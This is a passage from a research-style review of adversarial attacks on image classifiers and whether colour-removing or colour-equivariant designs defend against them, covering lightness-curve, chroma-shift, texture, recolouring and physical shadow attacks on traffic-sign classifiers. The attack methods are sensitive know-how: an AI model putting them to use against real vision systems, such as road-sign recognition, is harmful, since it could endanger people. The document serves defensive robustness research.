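No optimised recolouring attack on a colour-equivariant network seems to have been published. Lengyel et al. and Yang et al. tested their networks with fixed or random colour shifts. Without adversarial training, such a network would probably do about as badly against ReColorAdv as an ordinary one, because the attack uses small changes that the symmetry does not constrain. Sharing filters across hues might still make the features somewhat more stable, but it would take a test to find out how much that helps.

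### Evidence from rotated and rescaled pictures

*Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo, 2018) tested attacks on networks with built-in geometric symmetry. It rotated pictures by up to 10 degrees and moved them by up to 3 pixels, using a fixed grid of changes. The success rates for these changes are averages over the whole grid, not the worst case for each picture. The last column gives the success rates for an optimised white-box attack that bends the picture slightly. All rates exclude pictures that the network misclassified before the attack.

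| Dataset and network | Rotation | Movement | Both | Optimised bending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 1.2% | 2.6% | 6.2% | 92.6% |
| MNIST, 90-degree rotations and mirroring | 0.9% | 1.4% | 3.4% | 80.1% |
| MNIST, rotations by any angle | 4.8% | 17.6% | 20.5% | 77.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 77.9% | 88.8% | 88.4% | 83.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 90-degree rotations and mirroring | 52.1% | 66.5% | 70.1% | 83.1% |
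| ImageNet, ordinary | 6.5% | 3.4% | 6.8% | not tested |
| ImageNet, rotating filters | 5.4% | 4.3% | 5.7% | not tested |

The drop from 77.9% to 52.1% on CIFAR-10 looks encouraging for colour-equivariant networks, because the architecture apparently helped against rotations that its symmetry does not cover. A network built for 90-degree rotations guarantees nothing about a 10-degree rotation, just as CEConv with three hue rotations, spaced 120 degrees apart, guarantees nothing about a 40-degree hue shift.

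Some of this gain may come from the equivariant network being better overall, rather than from its extra symmetry. Its clean error was lower, at 6.1% against 8.9%, and it also did much better when pictures only moved sideways or up and down, a symmetry that ordinary convolutional networks have as well.

Oddly, the ordinary network hardly ever failed on birds, and the size of the rotation barely affected whether it failed. Dumont and colleagues suggest that it had learned especially stable features for birds. But a network that called every altered picture a bird would produce the same pattern, with an attack success rate of about 90%, close to the 88.8% for movement. If this is roughly what happened, the CIFAR-10 baseline is too weak to show what symmetry adds. On ImageNet, the differences are about one point, in either direction.

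On MNIST, the network built for rotations by any angle had practically the same clean error as the ordinary network but was four times as vulnerable to rotation. Its theoretically broader symmetry did not make it more robust, even to the change it was designed for.

Against the optimised bending attack, the symmetric networks did somewhat better on MNIST and no better on CIFAR-10. Dumont and colleagues also tried two standard attacks that change pixels separately, which fooled nearly all the networks completely. They conclude that rotation equivariance adds no significant robustness to such attacks.

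Wang and colleagues report the opposite for similar attacks. They built a ten-layer network in which every convolution is equivariant to 90-degree rotations, trained it on CIFAR-10 without adversarial examples, and attacked it by projected gradient descent. Its accuracy was 65.0% when each input value could change by up to 0.01, 52.4% at 0.03 and 12.5% at 0.10. An ordinary network with adversarial training scored 67.0% at 0.01 and 54.0% at 0.03, so symmetry seems to have protected the network almost as well as adversarial training at those limits.

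That result would be remarkable, but it needs stronger checks than the paper provides. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a cap of 0.03 is close to the usual 8/255. At that cap, Laidlaw and Feizi's attack left an undefended ResNet-32 with zero accuracy and an adversarially trained one with 30.6%. Both of Wang and colleagues' figures are much higher, so their attack was probably weaker or their scale different. Their projected gradient descent does far more damage than their one-step attack, so the gradients are at least partly usable. However, they tested only these two attacks, both of which rely on gradients.

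Their results for partly equivariant networks are mixed. One design processes the picture through ordinary, rotation-equivariant and scale-equivariant layers side by side. On CIFAR-100, with attack changes of up to 0.01, it kept 29.6% accuracy, compared with 24.7% with only the rotation branch added, 21.3% with only the scale branch and 2.5% for an ordinary network. On CIFAR-10 pictures that already had blur, noise or fog, the same design did worse under attack than the ordinary network, averaging 3.0% accuracy against 7.3%. Putting the equivariant layers one after another removed most of the benefit even on uncorrupted pictures.

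*Robust Perception through Equivariance* cites a 2021 study by Kamath and colleagues as evidence that encouraging equivariance during training lowers adversarial robustness. The paper's method avoids this by making the network's responses to an attacked picture more equivariant at test time.

These studies give a defender little reason to expect much protection outside the orbit. None of them altered colours, so they are only indirect evidence of what would happen to a colour-equivariant network.

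### Too much invariance

Most adversarial examples change the network's answer but not the correct one. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) describes the opposite failure, in which an attacker changes the correct answer while the network's stays the same. Making a network ignore more changes protects it from the first failure but can expose it to the second, because some of those changes affect the correct answer.

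Pooling confuses peppers, but its confusion of traffic lights in close-up is more serious. A pooled network with three rotations must give a pure red lamp in a black housing the same label as a pure green one. Because the guarantee holds exactly, one of the two labels is wrong, even on photographs that no attacker has altered.

Adding rotations to close the gaps between built-in hues makes the problem worse. A network with three rotations can distinguish the lemon and lime close-ups. With ten, the built-in hues are 36 degrees apart, and rotating the lemon's hue by one step brings it within 2 degrees of the lime's, so the network would have to distinguish the two fruits mostly by brightness and texture. The problem is smaller for pictures with several hues, which may be why more rotations raised accuracy on flowers.

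Random colour changes during training also make a network worse at using colour, and they don't provide the guarantee that built-in symmetry does. When Lengyel and colleagues added them to the test in which networks had to name both a digit and its colour, the ordinary and equivariant networks did no better than the pooled one.

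## Attacks through brightness, texture and local colour

Even if a defence cancelled every colour change, an attacker could still alter brightness and texture. The defence's benefit would depend on how heavily successful attacks rely on colour.

### Where ordinary attacks put their changes

Pestana, Akhtar and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Perturbations Prevail in the Y-Channel of the YCbCr Color Space*, measured how much common pixel attacks change luma and chroma. They attacked three ImageNet classifiers on 5,000 photographs, converted the pictures to YCbCr (Y is luma; Cb and Cr are chroma), and computed the distance between the original and attacked versions in each channel.

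The table gives their averages for a ResNet-50. FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single gradient step. PGD is projected gradient descent, and DDN is an iterative attack designed to keep the total change small. All three could change any colour channel. The cap is the largest change allowed per channel, on a scale of 0 to 1.

| Attack | Y (luma) | Cb | Cr |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, cap 0.01 | 6.40 | 4.24 | 4.20 |
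| FGSM, cap 0.04 | 8.60 | 5.20 | 5.10 |
| PGD, cap 0.01 | 6.50 | 4.40 | 4.52 |
| PGD, cap 0.04 | 9.09 | 5.98 | 6.10 |
| DDN, 20 steps | 2.89 | 1.92 | 2.09 |

Luma changes about one and a half times as much as either chroma channel, and Pestana and colleagues found that luma changed the most in all 5,000 pictures. In squared distance, however, the two chroma channels together account for nearly as much of the change as luma, whose share is between 51% and 58% in these rows.

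If an attack moved red, green and blue up or down at random, the conversion formula would make luma change only 2% to 7% more than a chroma channel. The observed gap is larger, which implies that the attacks tend to move all three channels of a pixel in the same direction, making the pixel lighter or darker.

The exact ratio may be unreliable. For DenseNet-121, another of the networks, raising FGSM's cap from 0.01 to 0.04 roughly quadruples the distances in red, green and blue, from 0.26 to about 1.01, but raises the luma distance only from 6.40 to 8.10. The luma distance should quadruple too, because the conversion from RGB is linear, so something else in the measurement, perhaps rounding, must have affected the YCbCr figures.

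Pestana and colleagues also ran attacks that change only luma. With changes capped at 0.005, just over one level out of 255, a luma-only version of PGD fooled the ResNet-50 on 99.0% of pictures, compared with 84.1% for ordinary PGD. With a cap of 0.01, the rates were 100% and 90.6%.

The sounder conclusion from this result is that luma alone is enough for an attack. An attacker who leaves chroma unchanged can still fool an undefended network on practically every picture with changes of two or three levels, and all of that change survives conversion to grayscale. They instead conclude that attacks are more efficient in luma, which can't be quite right, because raising a pixel's luma by some amount raises its red, green and blue by the same amount. Ordinary PGD could therefore have found every one of these changes under the same cap, and if it did worse, it was searching badly. Elsewhere in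 the paper, PGD with a cap of 0.01 leaves the same network with no correct answers on the same pictures.

### Two attacks on chroma alone

The opposite restriction, changing chroma and leaving luma alone, has produced one failure and one striking success.

Ho and Wookey (2020), in *The Human Visual System and Adversarial AI*, tried to hide an attack in chroma because people notice changes in brightness more readily than changes in colour. They computed an FGSM step for a small CIFAR-10 network, converted it to the luma-chroma space YUV, set the luma part to zero and converted the result back. This attack was "generally not able" to find an adversarial example.

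The conversion is linear and reversible, so their explanation that it works like a hash function and scrambles the change is unlikely. A simpler explanation is that removing luma discards much of the step. If FGSM adds 8 to all three channels of a pixel, the whole change is luma and none of it remains. If it changes them by +8, −8 and +8, the luma part is only −1.4, and the pixel still changes by about +9.4, −6.6 and +9.4 after luma is removed. With random signs, a quarter of the pixels would lose their entire change, and the figures of Pestana and colleagues suggest that the channels agree in sign more often than that. FGSM takes only one step, so it cannot search for a chroma change that would make up for the lost luma.

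Ho and Wookey used 100 pictures and gave no success rates, so their result says little about what a better search could do.

Aydin and colleagues ran a better search a year later. Their attack moves the contents of the chroma channels around rather than adding to them. It stores a small displacement for every pixel, and the pixel takes its U and V values from the displaced position, averaging the four nearest pixels when the position falls between them. Luma is unchanged. The result looks like a badly aligned colour print, with colours spilling slightly over the outlines.

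Every step is differentiable, so the attacker can adjust all the displacements by gradient descent, using up to 1,000 iterations in these tests. The attack fooled a ResNet-50 on 98.1% of CIFAR-10 pictures and an Inception-v3 network on 96.1% of NIPS2017 photographs. A gentler version that moves colours by less than one pixel succeeded on 88.8% and 86.8% respectively. The tests excluded the least colourful pictures from both datasets, including 97 of the 1,000 NIPS2017 photographs.

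The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because one removed the luma from a single step computed for all channels, while the other optimised the chroma change itself over many steps. Changing chroma alone can fool a network, but finding the right change requires optimising for it.

Adversarial training against pixel changes was a weak defence. The chroma shift still fooled a PGD-trained ResNet-50 on 67% of pictures.

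### Why grayscale stops the chroma shift

Grayscale conversion keeps only luma, which the chroma shift leaves unchanged. For example, the attack might move the chroma of a red petal, (200, 50, 50), one pixel over onto a green leaf, (50, 126, 50). The leaf pixel then becomes about (200, 50, 50) but keeps its luma of 94.6, so its grayscale value is 95 both before and after the attack.

The cancellation is imperfect because some combinations of luma and chroma fall outside the range a picture can store. Giving a pure yellow pixel the chroma of pure blue would require a blue value of about 452. Clipping this to 255 lowers the pixel's luma from 226 to about 203. Neighbouring pixels this vivid are rare in photographs, so the change in luma should usually be small. The protection is still an inference, though a very safe one.

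A grayscale defence is also easy to bypass. An attacker could add small changes in brightness or use stAdv, the 2018 attack from which Aydin and colleagues developed theirs, which displaces all three colour channels together. stAdv fooled the same CIFAR-10 network on 97.3% of pictures. Displacing luma works just as well on a gray picture as on a colour one.

Grayscale forces the attacker to make more visible changes, at least compared with the chroma-shift attack. Aydin and colleagues showed 77 people pairs of pictures and asked whether the second was the same as the first or slightly distorted. They answered "the same" for 87.0% of identical pairs, 77.5% of pairs with a chroma shift and 50.5% of pairs with stAdv. The test used only ten photographs.

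An attacker who is free to change luma can apparently be about as discreet as one who shifts only chroma, if automatic measures of visible difference are a fair guide to what people see. On CIFAR-10, the Carlini-Wagner attack, which optimises separate changes to all the pixel values, fooled the network every time and scored the same as the gentler chroma shift on both of the study's measures.

### Changing the lightness curve

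The most direct way past a colour defence is to change brightness so that it looks like different lighting. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *ALA*, built a white-box attack that does this with a single curve. They convert the picture to LAB and leave the colour channels, A and B, unchanged. The curve maps each lightness value to a new one, so pixels that start equally light end equally light. The attack is therefore a lightness-only relative of ReColorAdv.

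The curve consists of T straight pieces, normally 64, with slopes θ₁ to θ_T. For a lightness x between 0 and 1 that falls in piece t, the new lightness is

F(x) = (T / Σθ) · [θ_t · (x − (t − 1)/T) + (θ₁ + … + θ_(t−1))/T]

The factor in front makes the curve end at 1. If all the slopes are equal, F(x) = x and the image stays the same. With four pieces and slopes of 2, −1, 2 and 1, the curve swaps the lightness values 0.25 and 0.5, so a dark coat in front of a mid-gray wall becomes lighter than the wall.

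The attacker adjusts the slopes by 100 gradient steps. Huang and colleagues compared several versions on a ResNet-50, using 3,000 ImageNet photographs:

| Version of the attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Slopes must stay positive | 84.3% |
| Positive slopes, random starting curve | 85.6% |
| Negative slopes allowed | 94.2% |
| Negative slopes and random starting curve | 99.0% |
| The same, with limits to keep the picture natural | 97.5% |

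The first row is perhaps the most informative. Its curve has positive slopes, so it keeps the order of light and dark, and no object changes from lighter than its background to darker. This attack does little more than the tone curve in photo-editing software, but it still fools the network on more than four pictures in five.

The limits in the last row keep every lightness within the original picture's range and penalise flat stretches of the curve, which would merge different tones into one. This final version succeeded on 96.2% to 99.1% of pictures for three other ImageNet networks, and on 96.4% to 98.9% for three scene-recognition networks.

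They also tried the attack with real lamps. They photographed an object, computed an attack with a simpler curve of 16 pieces, rearranged the lamps to resemble the result and took a second photograph. This worked for 80% of 50 objects. They do not report how often a random rearrangement of the lamps would have worked, so it is unclear how much the computed attack contributed.

Grayscale conversion should do very little against an attack that applies a curve to LAB lightness. For a gray pixel, LAB lightness depends only on the gray value, so a curve over lightness is also a curve over gray values. For coloured pixels the two differ somewhat, but an attacker who knows about the conversion can optimise the curve for gray values directly. Gray-world correction would cancel a uniform brightening at most. A luminance-equivariant network has no guarantee against a curve that lightens some tones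 and darkens others.

No one seems to have tested the attack on any of these designs. The inference for grayscale is fairly strong, because ReColorAdv defeats grayscale networks that have no adversarial training.

### Shadows on traffic signs

A shadow darkens only part of a picture, whereas a curve changes equal tones equally throughout. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022) use shadows to attack traffic-sign classifiers in *Shadows can be Dangerous*. They place a triangle over the sign and multiply the LAB lightness inside it by a factor k, leaving the two colour channels unchanged. In photographs of real shadows, k averaged 0.43.

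The attacker chooses only the six coordinates of the triangle's three corners. The attacker needs no gradients, only the classifier's confidence in the correct label. The search uses particle swarm optimisation, which repeatedly moves a group of candidate triangles, drawing each towards the best position it has found so far and the best the group has found. The search stops when the classifier makes an error. If it runs out of iterations first, it can restart from new random triangles.

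The researchers tested small networks on two collections of signs, LISA from the United States and GTSRB from Germany. They removed pictures in which the sign was already dark.

| Lightness factor k | Success on LISA | Success on GTSRB |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (very dark shadow) | 100% | 97.4% |
| 0.43 (average shadow) | 98.2% | 90.5% |
| 0.55 | 93.2% | 84.3% |
| 0.70 (faint shadow) | 72.7% | 66.7% |

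With an average shadow, a successful attack needed about 91 queries to the classifier on LISA and 127 on GTSRB. For real signs, Zhong and colleagues optimised the triangle over random changes in viewpoint, brightness, blur and shadow strength, then cast the shadow and filmed the sign with an approaching camera. The classifier was wrong more than 95% of the time. *Time Traveling to Defend Against Adversarial Example Attacks in Image Classification* (2024) extends the attack to signs in Street View photographs.

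Converting the image to grayscale does not weaken the shadow. A pale gray patch of the sign drops from 198 to about 81 when k is 0.43. Gray-world correction can't lighten the triangular shadow without lightening everything else, and the invariant W still responds to the shadow's edges.

Geusebroek's invariants C and N look much better because they cancel shadows on matte surfaces, but they also discard every other edge where only brightness changes. An American speed-limit sign is black on white, so a classifier given only C or N would lose the number along with the shadow. The invariants might still be worth using for signs that differ in colour, such as a blue one and a red one.

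The digital version of the attack would probably get through C and N a little better than a real shadow would. The attack keeps A and B fixed while lightness falls, which makes the shaded area unnaturally colourful. In a real shadow, red, green and blue all shrink by roughly the same factor, so A and B shrink towards zero too.

Zhong and colleagues justify their choice with measurements showing that A and B in shadow averaged 0.99 and 0.90 of their values outside it. But image software usually stores these channels with 128 added, which pushes the ratios towards 1. If A falls from 20 to 11, for example, the stored values are 148 and 139, and their ratio is 0.94 instead of 0.55.

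All of this is inference, since none of the colour-removing designs has a published test against the shadow attack.

Newer lighting attacks combine shadow-like changes with colour. The coloured triangle of light that Zhao, Hu and colleagues used against CLIP in 2026 changes luma wherever it falls, and relighting a scene also changes luma. Yang and colleagues, who made the LightD relighting attack in 2025, argue that viewers can miss large changes because they have no original picture for comparison. That argument applies to brightness at least as well as to colour. A grayscale filter would remove the tint from these attacks but leave the uneven lighting. How much damage the lighting does without the tint is an open question that would be simple to test.

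### Texture from another picture

An attacker can also use texture, with little or no reliance on colour. Bhattad and colleagues, who created cAdv, also built tAdv, which adds some of another class's texture to a picture. In one of their examples, a lighthouse takes on texture from a picture of a nautilus shell, and the classifier labels it a nautilus.

The attack describes texture through the features of VGG19, an ordinary image classifier. Each feature has a map that records how strongly it responds at every position. For two features i and j in neighbouring layers, the attack multiplies their maps position by position and adds up the results:

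G(i, j) = Σ f_i(p) · f_j(p), summed over positions p

The sum is large if the two features tend to respond in the same places, as a fine-line detector and a curved-band detector might on a shell. Adding over all positions discards where this happens, so the numbers G describe texture rather than layout.

The attacker then changes the picture to reduce

250 · (difference between the G values of the two pictures) + 0.001 · (classification loss for the wrong label)

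The attack gives little weight to fooling the classifier directly, and most of its effect comes from copying the texture. It stops after 14 steps because longer runs make photographs look something like paintings. Texture from a random picture leaves obvious traces, so the attack uses the picture from the wrong class whose features are most similar to those of the original.

Each attack aimed for one particular wrong label, which is harder than causing just any error. The attacks succeeded on 98.0% of pictures for ResNet-50, 99.7% for DenseNet-121 and 99.5% for VGG19. The pictures came from ten ImageNet classes, and the classifier had labelled all of them correctly before the attack.

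None of the four colour designs should block this. Stripes, scales and fur consist largely of small differences in brightness, which grayscale conversion and gray-world correction both preserve. CIConv turns the picture into an edge map, and fine texture is made of edges. A colour-equivariant network's guarantee covers colour shifts, not added textures. tAdv surely copies some colour, because VGG19 takes colour pictures as input, so an unmodified attack might lose some strength against a grayscale network, but an attacker who knew about the conversion would optimise through it.

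Bhattad and colleagues did not test any of these designs. The closest evidence comes from the generator-based attack described earlier, which can change texture and shape as well as colour. It did more damage to a grayscale network than to a colour one.

### Recolouring one region at a time

Removing colour should weaken local colour attacks most, since they rely on colour alone. The two best-known examples hold the LAB lightness L fixed and change only the other two channels.

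ColorFool, by Shamsabadi and colleagues, uses a segmentation network to find people, plants, water and sky, and protects or restricts their colours. It can shift the colour of every other region by a random amount from the full range of A and B. It applies a small fraction of each shift in the first trials and a larger one in later trials, until the classifier makes an error. The attack searches randomly for colours that fool the model, using only the classifier's predictions.

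On ImageNet, ColorFool fooled a ResNet-50 on 91.7% of pictures, a ResNet-18 on 93.4% and AlexNet on 99.5%. On CIFAR-10, its success rates were between 97.1% and 100%. Adversarial training against small pixel changes did not protect against ColorFool. In a test with a larger CIFAR-10 network, a defence that included such training cut a standard pixel attack's success rate from 96.9% to 50.0%, but ColorFool's rose from 99.4% to 99.9%.

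cAdv replaces the random search with gradients. It starts from a colourisation network, which takes a picture's lightness channel along with a few hints, small patches of the true colour at marked positions, and fills in the rest. The attacker adjusts the hints and their positions until the recoloured picture receives the wrong label the attacker wants. Because the network has learned from real photographs, the new colours tend to be smooth and stop at the edges of objects.

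To keep the results plausible, Bhattad and colleagues group the picture's colours into eight clusters and measure the colourisation network's confidence in each. They take 50 true-colour hints from the four clusters with the highest confidence, so a road tends to stay gray while an umbrella can change colour. Local control greatly helps an attacker who wants a specific label. This version produced the chosen wrong label on 99.8% of pictures for ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 and on all of them for VGG19. In their own test, the 2018 hue and saturation attack, which adjusts only two numbers for the whole picture, produced the chosen label on 1.2%.

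When the attack changed the colourisation network itself and used no hints, the colours became unrealistic. Pictures altered to be classified as "golf cart" took on a green tint, and a gray road turned blue when the target was a tench, a freshwater fish. These colours suggest that the classifier had learned the usual surroundings of these classes as well as their appearance.

They also observed patches that differ from their surroundings in colour but not in brightness. Such patches are uncommon in photographs, where colour and brightness usually change together, so cAdv may succeed partly by giving the network patterns absent from its training data. A classifier that uses only lightness could not detect these patches.

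Because L differs from luma, a defender would need to choose carefully between them. For example, adding 60 to A turns a mid-gray wall from (128, 128, 128) to a strong pink, about (218, 75, 130). Its luma is then 124, so a grayscale classifier's input would barely change. Adding 100 gives a colour outside the RGB range, which clips to about (255, 0, 132). The wall's luma falls to 91, while its L moves only from about 54 to 55. A classifier that uses L instead of luma would therefore cancel much more of the effect of ColorFool and cAdv than ordinary grayscale conversion does, although clipping would still change L slightly.

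Grayscale's protection against these attacks is also inferred. Shamsabadi and colleagues tested ColorFool against median filters, JPEG compression and a reduction in the number of colour levels, but not grayscale. The attack still succeeded more than 60% of the time against each defence. Bhattad and colleagues found that JPEG compression, which usually stores chroma in less detail than luma, reduced cAdv's success rate against ResNet-50 from 99.8% to 42.6%. The success rates of attacks that change pixels separately fell even further, to between 11% and 18%, so the loss of colour detail is probably not the main reason for cAdv's drop. Neither group adapted its attack to the defence.

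The other colour designs offer less protection. Gray-world correction can't undo colour shifts that differ between regions, and a colour-equivariant network isn't guaranteed to resist them. W responds to edges in colour, so recolouring a wall changes its outline in the edge map.

Both attacks are of little use against a classifier that reads only L, so removing colour helps defend against them. But an attacker with white-box access can switch to a lightness curve, which has similar success rates and is no harder to compute.

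### Students of colour-blind teachers

Removing colour might still help indirectly if training without it made a network's other features more robust. *The Shape of Events* tests this idea. It mainly studies a ResNet-34 that learned partly from an event-camera model. This network withstood very small pixel changes better than an ordinary network did, possibly because event cameras record no colour.

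To check, the researchers trained three more students with the same architecture, one each from teachers trained on colour, grayscale and pure black-and-white pictures. The student of the event-camera model was more accurate than all three under FGSM and PGD attacks of up to 1/255. If removing colour were the cause, the students of the grayscale and black-and-white teachers should have matched it.

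Two other differences could affect the comparison. The three extra students trained with a lower learning rate, and the event-camera teacher was right only 48.4% of the time, so its predictions were probably less confident. The paper argues that the second difference cannot explain the pattern of results, but includes no experiment to rule it out.

A wider comparison in the same paper supports the same conclusion. The middle column gives average accuracy over ten fixed hue rotations, including no rotation. The last column gives the area under the accuracy curve for optimised PGD attacks of up to 1/255, so higher is better.

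| Training | Accuracy over fixed hue rotations | Score under pixel attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 61.8% | 6.2 |
| Event-camera teacher | 65.4% | 8.9 |
| Teacher trained on edge maps | 66.1% | 7.5 |
| Teacher trained on imitation event data | 58.4% | 10.2 |
| With pictures in altered textures | 62.3% | 6.5 |
| With random noise | 62.6% | 11.5 |
| Adversarial | 50.6% | 24.1 |

Resistance to colour changes and resistance to pixel changes seem to be largely separate properties. The network most robust to pixel attacks is also the most sensitive to hue rotation, and the one least affected by hue rotation gains little against pixel attacks. The imitation event data, like the real event data, contain no colour, because they are computed from differences between two slightly shifted grayscale copies of a photograph. The student of the teacher trained on them nevertheless became more sensitive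 to hue than an ordinary network, although it did better under attack than the student of the real event-camera model.

These attacks are far weaker than the usual 8/255, and none recoloured the pictures. The event-camera student's advantage also depended on how well the ordinary network was trained. When the researchers retrained both networks for longer and with more varied training, average accuracy under PGD was 16.3% for the student and 16.7% for the ordinary network. Under FGSM the student was clearly worse, at 28.7% against 34.7%.
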